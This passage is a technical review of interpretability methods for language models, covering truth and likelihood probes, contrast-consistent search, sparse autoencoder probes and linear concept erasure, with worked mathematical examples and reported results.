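They also built a dataset of 10,000 passages of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A probe trained on these passages learns to detect likelihood rather than truth. It was accurate on the Spanish translations but did worse than chance on datasets where likelihood and truth conflict. A probe that stays accurate on those datasets must be using something other than likelihood.

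A probe trained only on the plain city statements might still rely on likelihood, or on what Marks and Tegmark call "close association" between a city and a country. In the early layers of Llama 2 13B, the direction that separates true from false city statements is roughly opposite to the one for negated statements. The two directions are at right angles in the middle layers and align in later layers.

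Training on both kinds of statement removes most of the shortcut. If the two sets have the same size and spread, likelihood correlates with truth at only about (0.85 − 0.63)/2 = 0.11 in the combined data. Devbunova used the same crossed design for prompt format. Training on both kinds of statement also improved the probes' accuracy on other datasets, mainly because they got better at negated Spanish statements.

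In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. This shows the direction isn't tied to one topic. It is weaker evidence that the probes track truth rather than likelihood, because the two correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish translations.

Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models linearly represent information about truth beyond the plausibility of the text. The failure of the likelihood probe supports this well, although they compared separate probes and did not measure how much the internal features add once log probability is known. They acknowledge that, because their statements are simple and uncontroversial, they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

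### Searching without labels

Supervised truth probes need labels from people, who make mistakes and can't label questions they can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so exactly one version is true. The versions differ most obviously in their last word, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" version's activation, and does the same for the "No" versions.

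A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, the confidence loss, which is small only if at least one of the probabilities is near zero.

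Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS got a little help from labels, because its loss doesn't determine which of the two groups CCS finds is the true one, so Burns and colleagues scored whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

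"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tried to make the models' answers worse without changing what the models know, by starting each prompt with questions answered wrongly. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Since the wrong examples make further wrong answers more probable, this is some evidence that CCS was not just detecting which answers the model finds likely. But the misleading prefix had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

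### Other features that satisfy the loss

Likelihood is a counterexample to Burns and colleagues' argument that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. If we rescale a model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" to add up to one, the consistency loss is exactly zero, and the confidence loss is small whenever the model strongly prefers one answer.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved something more general. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with value 1 or 0. Set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Then

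$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0,$$

which is the lowest possible loss. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected loss, shows that any CCS probe can be turned into one that has the same loss but classifies questions by any property one likes. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, these theorems don't show that a linear probe could compute the property or that training would find it. For that they ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind.

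In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Two simpler unsupervised methods, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variation) and k-means clustering, now sorted the prompts by the added word. CCS did the same from many of its random starting points.

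This is surprising because the same word appears in both versions of a pair, so a direction that only marked "Banana" would push $p^+$ and $p^-$ the same way and violate consistency. The activations must also contain some combination of the added word and the answer that is more prominent than the review's sentiment.

The second experiment used a more natural prompt, which described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In the third, Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer.

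Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. PCA does not use consistency, yet its predictions matched those of CCS more often than would be expected from two independent methods of the same accuracy, which suggests that CCS's loss contributes little. The experiments show convincingly how the methods can go wrong, but it is less clear what the probes found. Farquhar and colleagues note that the Alice probe may only detect whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match. It could instead be detecting likelihood, because the prompt makes Alice's answer the probable continuation. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

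Hänni, writing for a group of researchers on the forum LessWrong, proposed requiring the feature to satisfy more of the relations that truth satisfies, such as the rules of logical inference, until no other natural concept fits them all. This would rule out "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would rule out the beliefs of a character the model is simulating, since those can be as logically consistent as the model's own. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead groups the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, to make the distracting features less prominent before the search begins.

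### Contrast-consistent search as an eigenproblem

CCS can also give different results from different random starting points. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) ran it 30 times per dataset on Llama 2 7B. On the city statements, it was 99% accurate every time. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%.

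They traced part of the problem to the confidence loss. Probes trained on that term alone still averaged 98% on the cities, while probes trained on the consistency loss alone averaged 70%. Other ways of stopping the probe from answering 0.5 to everything didn't help, so the confidence loss must do more than rule out that answer. A probability near 0 or 1 requires a large projection onto the probe's direction, so the term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. This helps because, along a direction with hardly any variation, every probability is close to 0.5 and the probe is consistent whatever the direction represents. The pull towards high variation also fits the finding that CCS favours prominent features.

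Schouten and Bloem's remedy is to ask for consistency relative to how much the activations vary. Let $X^+$ and $X^-$ be matrices whose rows are the centred activations of the "Yes" and "No" versions, and let $C = X^+ + X^-$. Whatever the two versions share adds up in $C$, and whatever is opposite cancels. They look for directions $n$ along which $C$ varies much less than the activations themselves, which are solutions of

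$$\big(C^\top C - X^{+\top}X^+ - X^{-\top}X^-\big)\, n = \lambda n.$$

This is an eigenproblem, a standard problem that computers solve directly, without a random starting point. Expanding $C^\top C$ leaves only the cross terms, so for a direction of length one

$$\lambda = 2\sum_i (n^\top x_i^+)(n^\top x_i^-).$$

The value is most negative when the two versions of each question lie far out on opposite sides.

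The new method matched CCS wherever CCS was reliable, and elsewhere usually fell between CCS's best and worst runs. It also returns a ranked list of directions rather than one, which helps diagnose failures. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, CCS averaged 59%, and two directions stood out in the new method's list. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores on the first direction and found that it followed sentiment, with "His guests went hungry" at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second direction predicted the right answers with 70% accuracy.

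The eigenproblem therefore removes the dependence on the starting point and shows when a dataset contains several contrasts. The ambiguity that Farquhar and colleagues identified remains, because someone still has to read examples or use labels to decide which direction is truth. Even a direction that clearly ranks first could be the wrong one. And since $\lambda$ is an absolute amount, a prominent feature still ranks above a faint one. A version based on ratios avoids this in principle, but performed about the same.

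On city statements with and without "not", the method found one direction for truth, a second for whether the statement would be true without the "not", and a third for negation. The second is close to likelihood, since a model gives the right country a high probability in either case. Schouten and Bloem report that the three directions are orthogonal. The method guarantees this, because a symmetric matrix like the one above always has orthogonal eigenvectors, so the result is not evidence about the angle between the model's representations of truth and likelihood.

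### Reading and writing directions

The angle matters because it determines what a probe picks up. Suppose a model writes truth along $t = (1, 0)$ and likelihood along $u = (0.5, 0.87)$, which are 60 degrees apart. A statement's activation is

$$h = T\,t + L\,u,$$

where $T$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $L$ is $+1$ for a likely statement and $-1$ for an unlikely one.

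If truth and likelihood are uncorrelated in the data, likelihood averages out within each class and the difference of class means is $2t$. A probe along $t$ gives the score $h^\top t = T + 0.5L$. Although $t$ is exactly the direction along which the model represents truth, the score still depends on likelihood half as strongly as on truth.

Now let the correlation be $r$, with as many true statements as false ones. The average of $L$ is $r$ for true statements and $-r$ for false ones, so the difference of means is $2(t + r u)$. For $r = 0.5$ this is $(2.5, 0.87)$. Its response to truth is 2.5 and its response to likelihood is $2.5 \times 0.5 + 0.87 \times 0.87 = 2.0$, or 80% as strong. In general, if $c = t^\top u$ is the overlap, the ratio is

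$$\frac{c + r}{1 + c\,r}.$$

Overlap in the model and correlation in the data do equal harm. With an overlap of 0.5, the correlation of 0.85 in Marks and Tegmark's city statements would give a ratio of 0.95, and the 0.11 in the combined data would give 0.58. (The overlap here is invented.)

Without noise, all these probes would still classify every statement correctly. As with prompt format, the proxy can reverse the classification only if it shifts the activations further than the target does.

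There is a direction that ignores likelihood altogether, $n = (0.87, -0.5)$, which is at right angles to $u$:

| Probe direction | Response to truth | Response to likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, difference of means without correlation | 1 | 0.5 |
| $(2.5, 0.87)$, difference of means with correlation 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| $(0.87, -0.5)$, reading direction | 0.87 | 0 |

The direction $n$ is good for reading truth from an activation, but the model writes truth along $t$. Since $n \approx 1.15\,t - 0.58\,u$, adding $n$ to an activation would make the model represent the statement as both more true and less likely. Changing truth alone requires adding $t$. The directions $n$ and $t$ coincide only if $t$ and $u$ are at right angles, and many pairs of features can't be at right angles in a model that stores more features than it has dimensions.

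Neuroscientists met the same problem in brain recordings. Haufe and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), distinguish a filter, the weights that best extract a signal, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the recordings. They warn that a filter can put a large weight on a sensor whose activity is statistically independent of the process under study. In the example above, the second coordinate of $h$ contains only likelihood, yet $n$ gives it a weight of $-0.5$ to cancel the likelihood in the first coordinate. The weights of $n$ therefore don't show where the model stores truth.

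The remedy that Haufe and colleagues propose is to multiply the filter $w$ by the covariance matrix of the data, which gives the pattern $a = \Sigma w$. In our example,

$$\Sigma n = 0.87\,(t + r\,u).$$

This transformation recovers $t$ if truth and likelihood are uncorrelated in the data, but otherwise it returns the difference of means, which still includes likelihood. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) makes the same connection for language models, where the pattern for the standard linear discriminant is the difference of means. The transformation therefore corrects for overlap between features but not for correlation in the data. Correcting for that correlation requires data in which truth and likelihood vary independently.

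Training a probe for accuracy doesn't reliably produce $n$ either. If we add random noise of variance 1 in every direction and keep the correlation at 0.5, the standard linear discriminant responds to likelihood 55% as strongly as to truth. Likelihood is a useful clue when the truth signal is noisy, so an accurate probe will use it.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) recommends the difference of means for specifying a concept. Its results on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter towards the pattern. Marks and Tegmark's interventions support the same conclusion. They added probe directions to a model's activations for false Spanish translations and measured how far its answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the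 model called the false translations "TRUE" as confidently as it does true statements.

| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The two kinds of truth probe classified these statements about equally well. The large gaps in the 13B model are therefore what we'd expect if logistic regression finds something closer to a reading direction. In the 70B model, the gap nearly disappears for the plain city statements.

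The last row gives a reason to interpret interventions cautiously, because a likelihood direction learned from text without factual claims changed the models' verdicts on truth nearly as much as some of the truth directions did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and likelihood are closely correlated for Spanish translations, but they leave the question open. Repeating the intervention on the negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would show whether the likelihood direction still moves verdicts towards "TRUE".

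### How training can produce a truth code

Natural text contains many clues to whether a statement is true, such as an encyclopaedic style. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, asked whether a truth direction could arise without these clues. They trained small transformers on four-token sequences made up of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In a fraction $\rho$ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. The two kinds don't differ in style or topic, but a wrong first attribute is a sign that the second will be wrong too.

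A model that uses this can predict the last token better. With many possible attributes, the improvement is the binary entropy of $\rho$, which is 1 bit when half the sequences are true but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In the simplest version, with one layer and fixed, uniform attention, Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how the model distinguishes true subject-attribute pairs from false ones. The layer turns the subject "France" into −France + Paris, and the attribute "Paris" into +France − Paris. These two cancel because the pair is correct. If the attribute is "Rome" instead, the sum is −France + Paris + Italy − Rome, which has a squared length of 4 when all the weights are 1. False pairs therefore leave a longer vector than true ones.

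Layer normalisation then divides the whole activation by its length. The activation is shorter after a true pair, so dividing by its length makes the prediction for the second attribute stronger and the model more confident. Normalisation also makes the true and false cases linearly separable. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear separator exists in this model without it.

When all the parameters were trained on data in which 99% of sequences were true, the model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. The linear truth code appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. It still appeared, more slowly, when 99.9% of sequences were true, but not when all of them were. Small transformers trained on ordinary factual sentences, one type of fact at a time, went through the same two phases.

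Whether this happens in large models depends partly on whether falsehoods cluster in real text. In a set of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence, because the label covers events that an article says did not happen, and a truthful article can mention several of them. A more direct test used Llama 3 8B. After two false sentences, the model gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements to the model's activations tended to raise that probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues regard the toy model as a proof of concept and don't claim that large models use the same mechanism.

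The toy data removes style and topic as proxies, but not likelihood. The correct attribute is defined as the one that most often follows its subject in training, so every true pair is also likely. If a corpus repeated a misconception more often than the fact, this mechanism would presumably mark the misconception as true. One could test this by training the same model on data in which some subjects usually appear with a wrong attribute, except in sequences whose other pair is reliably correct. A code for truth and a code for frequency would then give different results for those subjects.

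## Separating correlated concepts with sparse features and erasure

The overlap between truth and likelihood in the last example was invented, but feature directions probably overlap in real models too. These models seem to store far more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, and a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. When directions overlap, a probe for one feature can also pick up others, and this contamination is called interference.

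Researchers have tried to separate overlapping concepts by splitting activations into many sparse features and by erasing one concept to see what is left of the other.

### How correlated data shapes the overlap

Suppose a model stores two features, each either 0 or 1, in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that replaces negative values with zero (a ReLU) recovers $f_1$ unless both features are active at once. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, this decoder explains about 99% of the variance in $f_1$. A linear decoder can explain at most half, however rare the features are. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this case to show that whether a stored feature can be recovered depends on the decoder.

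The arrangement suits rare, unrelated features. If the two often occurred together, they would often cancel. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied correlated features by training a small network to compress a list of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage from Wikipedia, then reconstruct the list. If $f_j$ is 1 when word $j$ occurs and $w_j$ is the direction the network gives that word, the reconstruction of word $i$ is

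$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i^\top w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the signal, the sum is the interference and $b_i$ is a constant. Interference between unrelated words is noise, which the ReLU can remove if $b_i$ is negative, but interference between words that occur together can help the reconstruction. For example, a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so if the two words' directions partly align, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas".

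The trained networks did arrange words this way. In one with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, with words like "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. Words also clustered by meaning when the network had only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues penalised large weights, because sharing directions among related words takes less total weight than giving each word its own direction.

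This matters for probing because a good proxy by definition correlates with the target. These results suggest that overlap in the model and correlation in the data tend to occur together, whereas the earlier calculation treated them as separate sources of contamination. How strongly this holds in a language model is unknown. The network only had to reconstruct word lists, and in a smaller experiment with 12 features, the overlap disappeared once there were 12 dimensions.

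### Splitting activations into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. In its simplest form, it computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d,$$

where $z$ has many more entries than the activation $h$. Training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction. If only a few features are active on any input, it may be possible to work out which few directions were added together, even though the directions overlap.

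An SAE trains without labels, so correlations between the labels in a researcher's dataset can't distort the features it learns, but correlations in its training text still can. If two concepts nearly always occur together, one shared feature gives a sparser description than two separate ones.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features make better probes. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another, and recorded Gemma-2-9B's last-token activations. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The features are computed from the activations, so they can at most make a concept easier to extract.

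Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much SAE probes add to five ordinary methods: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options and compared the two results. They call this comparison the "quiver of arrows". Because the method is chosen on validation data, trying many SAEs does not inflate the test result.

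With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more in harder conditions:

- With scarce data (2 to 1,024 training examples), adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement.
- The same was true with imbalanced classes, where positive cases made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
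- With up to half the training labels flipped, validation scores are unreliable, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better.
- On eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance by being in another language, logistic regression did better on average.

One feature shows why the SAE probes generalized poorly when the language changed. It responded to the English words "living room" rather than to their meaning, so its AUROC for detecting the phrase fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 after translation into French.

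An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues also found one under some conditions. When the SAE probe used each feature's highest value over all the tokens in the prompt, it beat the ordinary methods on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% when it used only the last token. But the ordinary methods were still limited to the last token. When they could also include a probe that used every token, the figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from giving the SAE probe more of the text.

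SAE features did help diagnose datasets. A feature that separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. Another feature, for ungrammatical sentences, conflicted with many labels in a standard grammar dataset, and a vote among three language models later rejected 25% of those labels. Ordinary logistic regression also led to both discoveries. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was right more often than logistic regression, perhaps because a classifier with one input can't learn many wrong labels.

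This is strong evidence that the SAEs tested don't improve on a good set of ordinary probes. But the quiver picks a single method each time, so it wouldn't show a gain from combining an SAE probe's predictions with another probe's. It also measures accuracy, and an SAE feature could be less accurate than a probe but less contaminated by a proxy.

### Concepts with known correlations

To measure contamination, researchers need to know how strongly the concepts are correlated. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They then set the correlation between two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, anywhere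 from 0 to 1 by repeating sentences that had both.

They trained probes and several kinds of SAE on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested them on sentences without the correlation. They scored each SAE by how strongly a concept correlated with the single feature that best matched it, and each probe by how strongly the concept correlated with the probe's output.

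At correlations of up to 0.9, probes found the concepts better than the other methods did, usually by a wide margin. Their scores held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined. One type of SAE, trained on the differences between pairs of activations, scored lower, but its scores stayed steady even at a correlation of 1. Most SAE features predicted only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Predicting a concept nearly as well as possible usually took about ten features.

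Mueller and colleagues conclude that, with the best architecture, correlated concepts may not be a concern unless the correlation is nearly complete. But in some datasets, such as the usual training data for evaluation awareness, the concepts are completely correlated, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no method can separate such concepts without further assumptions.

They then tested whether changing one concept leaves the others alone. For each concept, they set its best-matching SAE feature to five times its highest normal value and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how every concept changed. Selectivity is the size of the change in the intended concept divided by the total size of the changes in the others. It would be very large if the feature affected only its own concept. These are the averages:

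| Type of SAE | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

In every case the side effects added up to more than the intended effect. The total covers seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "fantasy", so a selectivity of 0.5 means each changed, on average, by about a quarter as much as the target.

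The correlation in the SAE's training data made no consistent difference, so it can't be the main cause of the side effects. Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2$ of at least 0.98), so the features didn't interfere with each other. Each feature still changed several concepts.

A feature can therefore detect a concept cleanly but control it poorly. Mueller and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that the SAE features that detect a concept in the input mostly differ from those that control it in the output. The size of the intervention may also contribute, since an intervention at five times the highest normal value takes the activations well outside their usual range.

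### Accurate probes for the wrong concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what it detects. They used the image classifier ResNet50 and 148 concepts such as "horse". For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that the probe wrongly classified as containing the concept, and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without the concept.

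The second probe's training data contained no horses. Yet across all the concepts, probes trained this way detected the actual concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept, such as the field behind a horse. The 74% figure shows that a probe can be fairly accurate without training on any example of its concept. The similarity of the directions is weaker evidence, because the second probe was trained on the first probe's false positives. Even if the first probe had found the network's true horse direction, its false positives would be images that lie far along that direction, perhaps of cows, and a probe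 trained on them would recover much of the same direction. Choosing the false positives with an unrelated detector would avoid this problem.

### Removing a concept from activations

Concept erasure changes the activations so that a given class of probes can no longer predict a concept. An early method, from *Null It Out* (2020), is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear probe with weights $w$ for the concept, then removes the part of every activation that lies along $w$:

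$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w.$$

A new probe can usually still predict the concept from other directions, so INLP repeats the two steps until no probe succeeds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection could replace 35 rounds of INLP in an experiment on gender in word vectors. This projection removes the direction between the two class averages and disturbs the rest of the space less than INLP does.

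*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection is enough. It proves that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. If the averages are equal, a linear predictor's average output is the same for every class. Because the usual training losses are convex, varying the output around that average cannot lower the expected loss, so the best linear predictor can ignore the activations.

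The LEACE method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. If $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $W^+$ reverses this and $\mu$ is the average activation, then

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu),$$

where $P$ projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the concept. For a concept with two values, this simplifies to

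$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. In the terms of Haufe and colleagues, LEACE reads the concept with the filter $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ and subtracts it along the pattern $\delta$.

Applying LEACE to BERT's representations of short biographies reduced a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender to chance. The accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

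*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't extend to AUROC, because a linear score can still be informative by that measure when the classes have equal averages. Suppose one class always scores 0, while the other scores 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, but the AUROC is 0.9.

### Erasing a proxy and probing again

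The example of truth and likelihood shows what one measures by erasing a proxy and probing for the target in what is left. There, a statement's activation was $h = T\,t + L\,u$, with $T$ and $L$ equal to $\pm 1$ for truth and likelihood, and $r$ the correlation between them. The average activations of likely and unlikely statements differ by $\delta = 2(u + r\,t)$. Erasing likelihood with LEACE leaves

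$$r(h) = (T - rL)\,t.$$

The angle between $t$ and $u$ has dropped out, so overlap alone does no harm here. If truth and likelihood are uncorrelated in the data, exactly the truth signal remains. If they are correlated, LEACE also removes the part of truth that likelihood predicts. For $r = 0.5$, these amounts remain along $t$:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True and likely | 1 | 0.5 |
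| True and unlikely | 1 | 1.5 |
| False and likely | −1 | −1.5 |
| False and unlikely | −1 | −0.5 |

A linear regression on the remainder explains $1 - r^2$ of the variance in truth, or 75%, and likelihood alone explains the other $r^2$, or 25%. In this noise-free example, erasing and probing again therefore gives the same answer as conditional probing. It measures only what the activations add to likelihood, not everything they contain about truth. With the correlation of 0.85 that Marks and Tegmark found for statements about cities, the remainder would explain only 28% of the variance.

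The table also shows that erasure can leave the proxy in place among cases with the same target. Among true statements, those with a value of 0.5 are always likely and those with 1.5 are always unlikely. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes removing a concept on average across all cases from removing it within each class of the task. The BERT experiment shows signs of the same problem. One measure of bias was the difference between how often the classifier recognised men and women of the same profession. LEACE reduced this difference from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 after the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased activations.

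Another method, SPLINCE, removes the concept while preserving how the activations covary with the target. In the example it would leave $(T - rL)/(1 - r^2)$, the same mixture on a larger scale. It is better to fit the eraser on crossed data, where $r = 0$. The eraser then removes $L\,u$ and leaves $T\,t$, and one can apply it to other data. A probe for likelihood may still succeed on that data, but only because truth predicts likelihood there.

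### Amnesic probing

Erasing a concept can also test whether a model uses it, by showing how much worse the model's output becomes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test with BERT and found that a probe's accuracy on a property doesn't correlate with how much the model needs that property.

The result depends on the erasure method. *LEACE* repeats the experiment for part of speech. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a probe could still beat guessing. LEACE removed 17. Erasure with INLP hurt the model's performance most in layer 6, while erasure with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect in layer 11. Much of the damage from INLP may have come from removing hundreds of other dimensions, so someone using only INLP might have mistakenly concluded that BERT relies on part of speech mainly in its middle layers.

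The same paper then erases part of speech at every layer of larger models. The table gives each model's prediction error in bits per byte, so lower is better. SAL is an older linear eraser that doesn't account for correlations between the dimensions. The last column gives the error when predicting from token frequency alone.

| Model | Unchanged | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
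|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech. Erasing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, which supports that conclusion. But Pythia 12B's error after erasure is higher than the error from using token frequency alone. A model that had lost only part of speech should still be able to use context in other ways, so the erasure must have disrupted something else, possibly word identity, which correlates closely with part of speech.

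### Traces that survive linear erasure

A non-linear probe can find a concept even when the classes have equal averages. If one class always has the value 0 along some direction and the other has +1 or −1 equally often, the averages are equal and a linear probe learns nothing. LEACE would leave these activations unchanged, but a probe that squares the value would separate the classes perfectly.

If a researcher erases a proxy linearly and then finds the target with a neural network, the network may have recovered the proxy. A linear probe is safer because its score can't correlate with the proxy on the data used to fit the eraser.

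In amnesic probing, the layers after the erasure are non-linear, so they can use information that a linear probe can't. For example, in the simplest transformer of Ravfogel and colleagues, no linear probe could use a truth signal until layer normalisation made it readable. If erasing a concept doesn't change the output, the model may still have used a trace of the concept that the eraser missed.

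*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove such traces by training a neural network to predict the concept and using its gradients to adjust each activation. But *LEACE* reports that earlier erasers built for one family of non-linear functions worked poorly against other families. It conjectures that no practical method can stop every non-linear probe without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

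### Damage to correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that erasure can damage the target even in conditions that seem ideal. They assumed that the proxy and the target occupy separate dimensions, and that a linear probe can predict the proxy perfectly from the proxy's dimensions alone. But many training methods maximize the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. If the target also predicts the proxy for those examples, tilting the boundary towards the target widens the margin. The probe then gives the target some weight, and projecting out the probe's direction mixes the two concepts in a way that later rounds of INLP can't undo.

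To test it, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same proxy value, so the classifiers didn't use the proxy and erasing it should have made no difference. One classifier decided whether a sentence contradicts another, and the proxy was the presence of negation words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. Erasing the proxy with INLP reduced this classifier to random guessing whenever the contradiction and negation labels were correlated in the data used for erasure, but not when they were uncorrelated. On two tasks with tweets, accuracy fell below 60% when the task and proxy labels were correlated.

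Under amnesic probing, these drops would count as evidence that the classifiers had used the proxy, when they had not. Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier detected number words and the proxy was sentence length. By the time its accuracy began to fall, changing the length of a sentence shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

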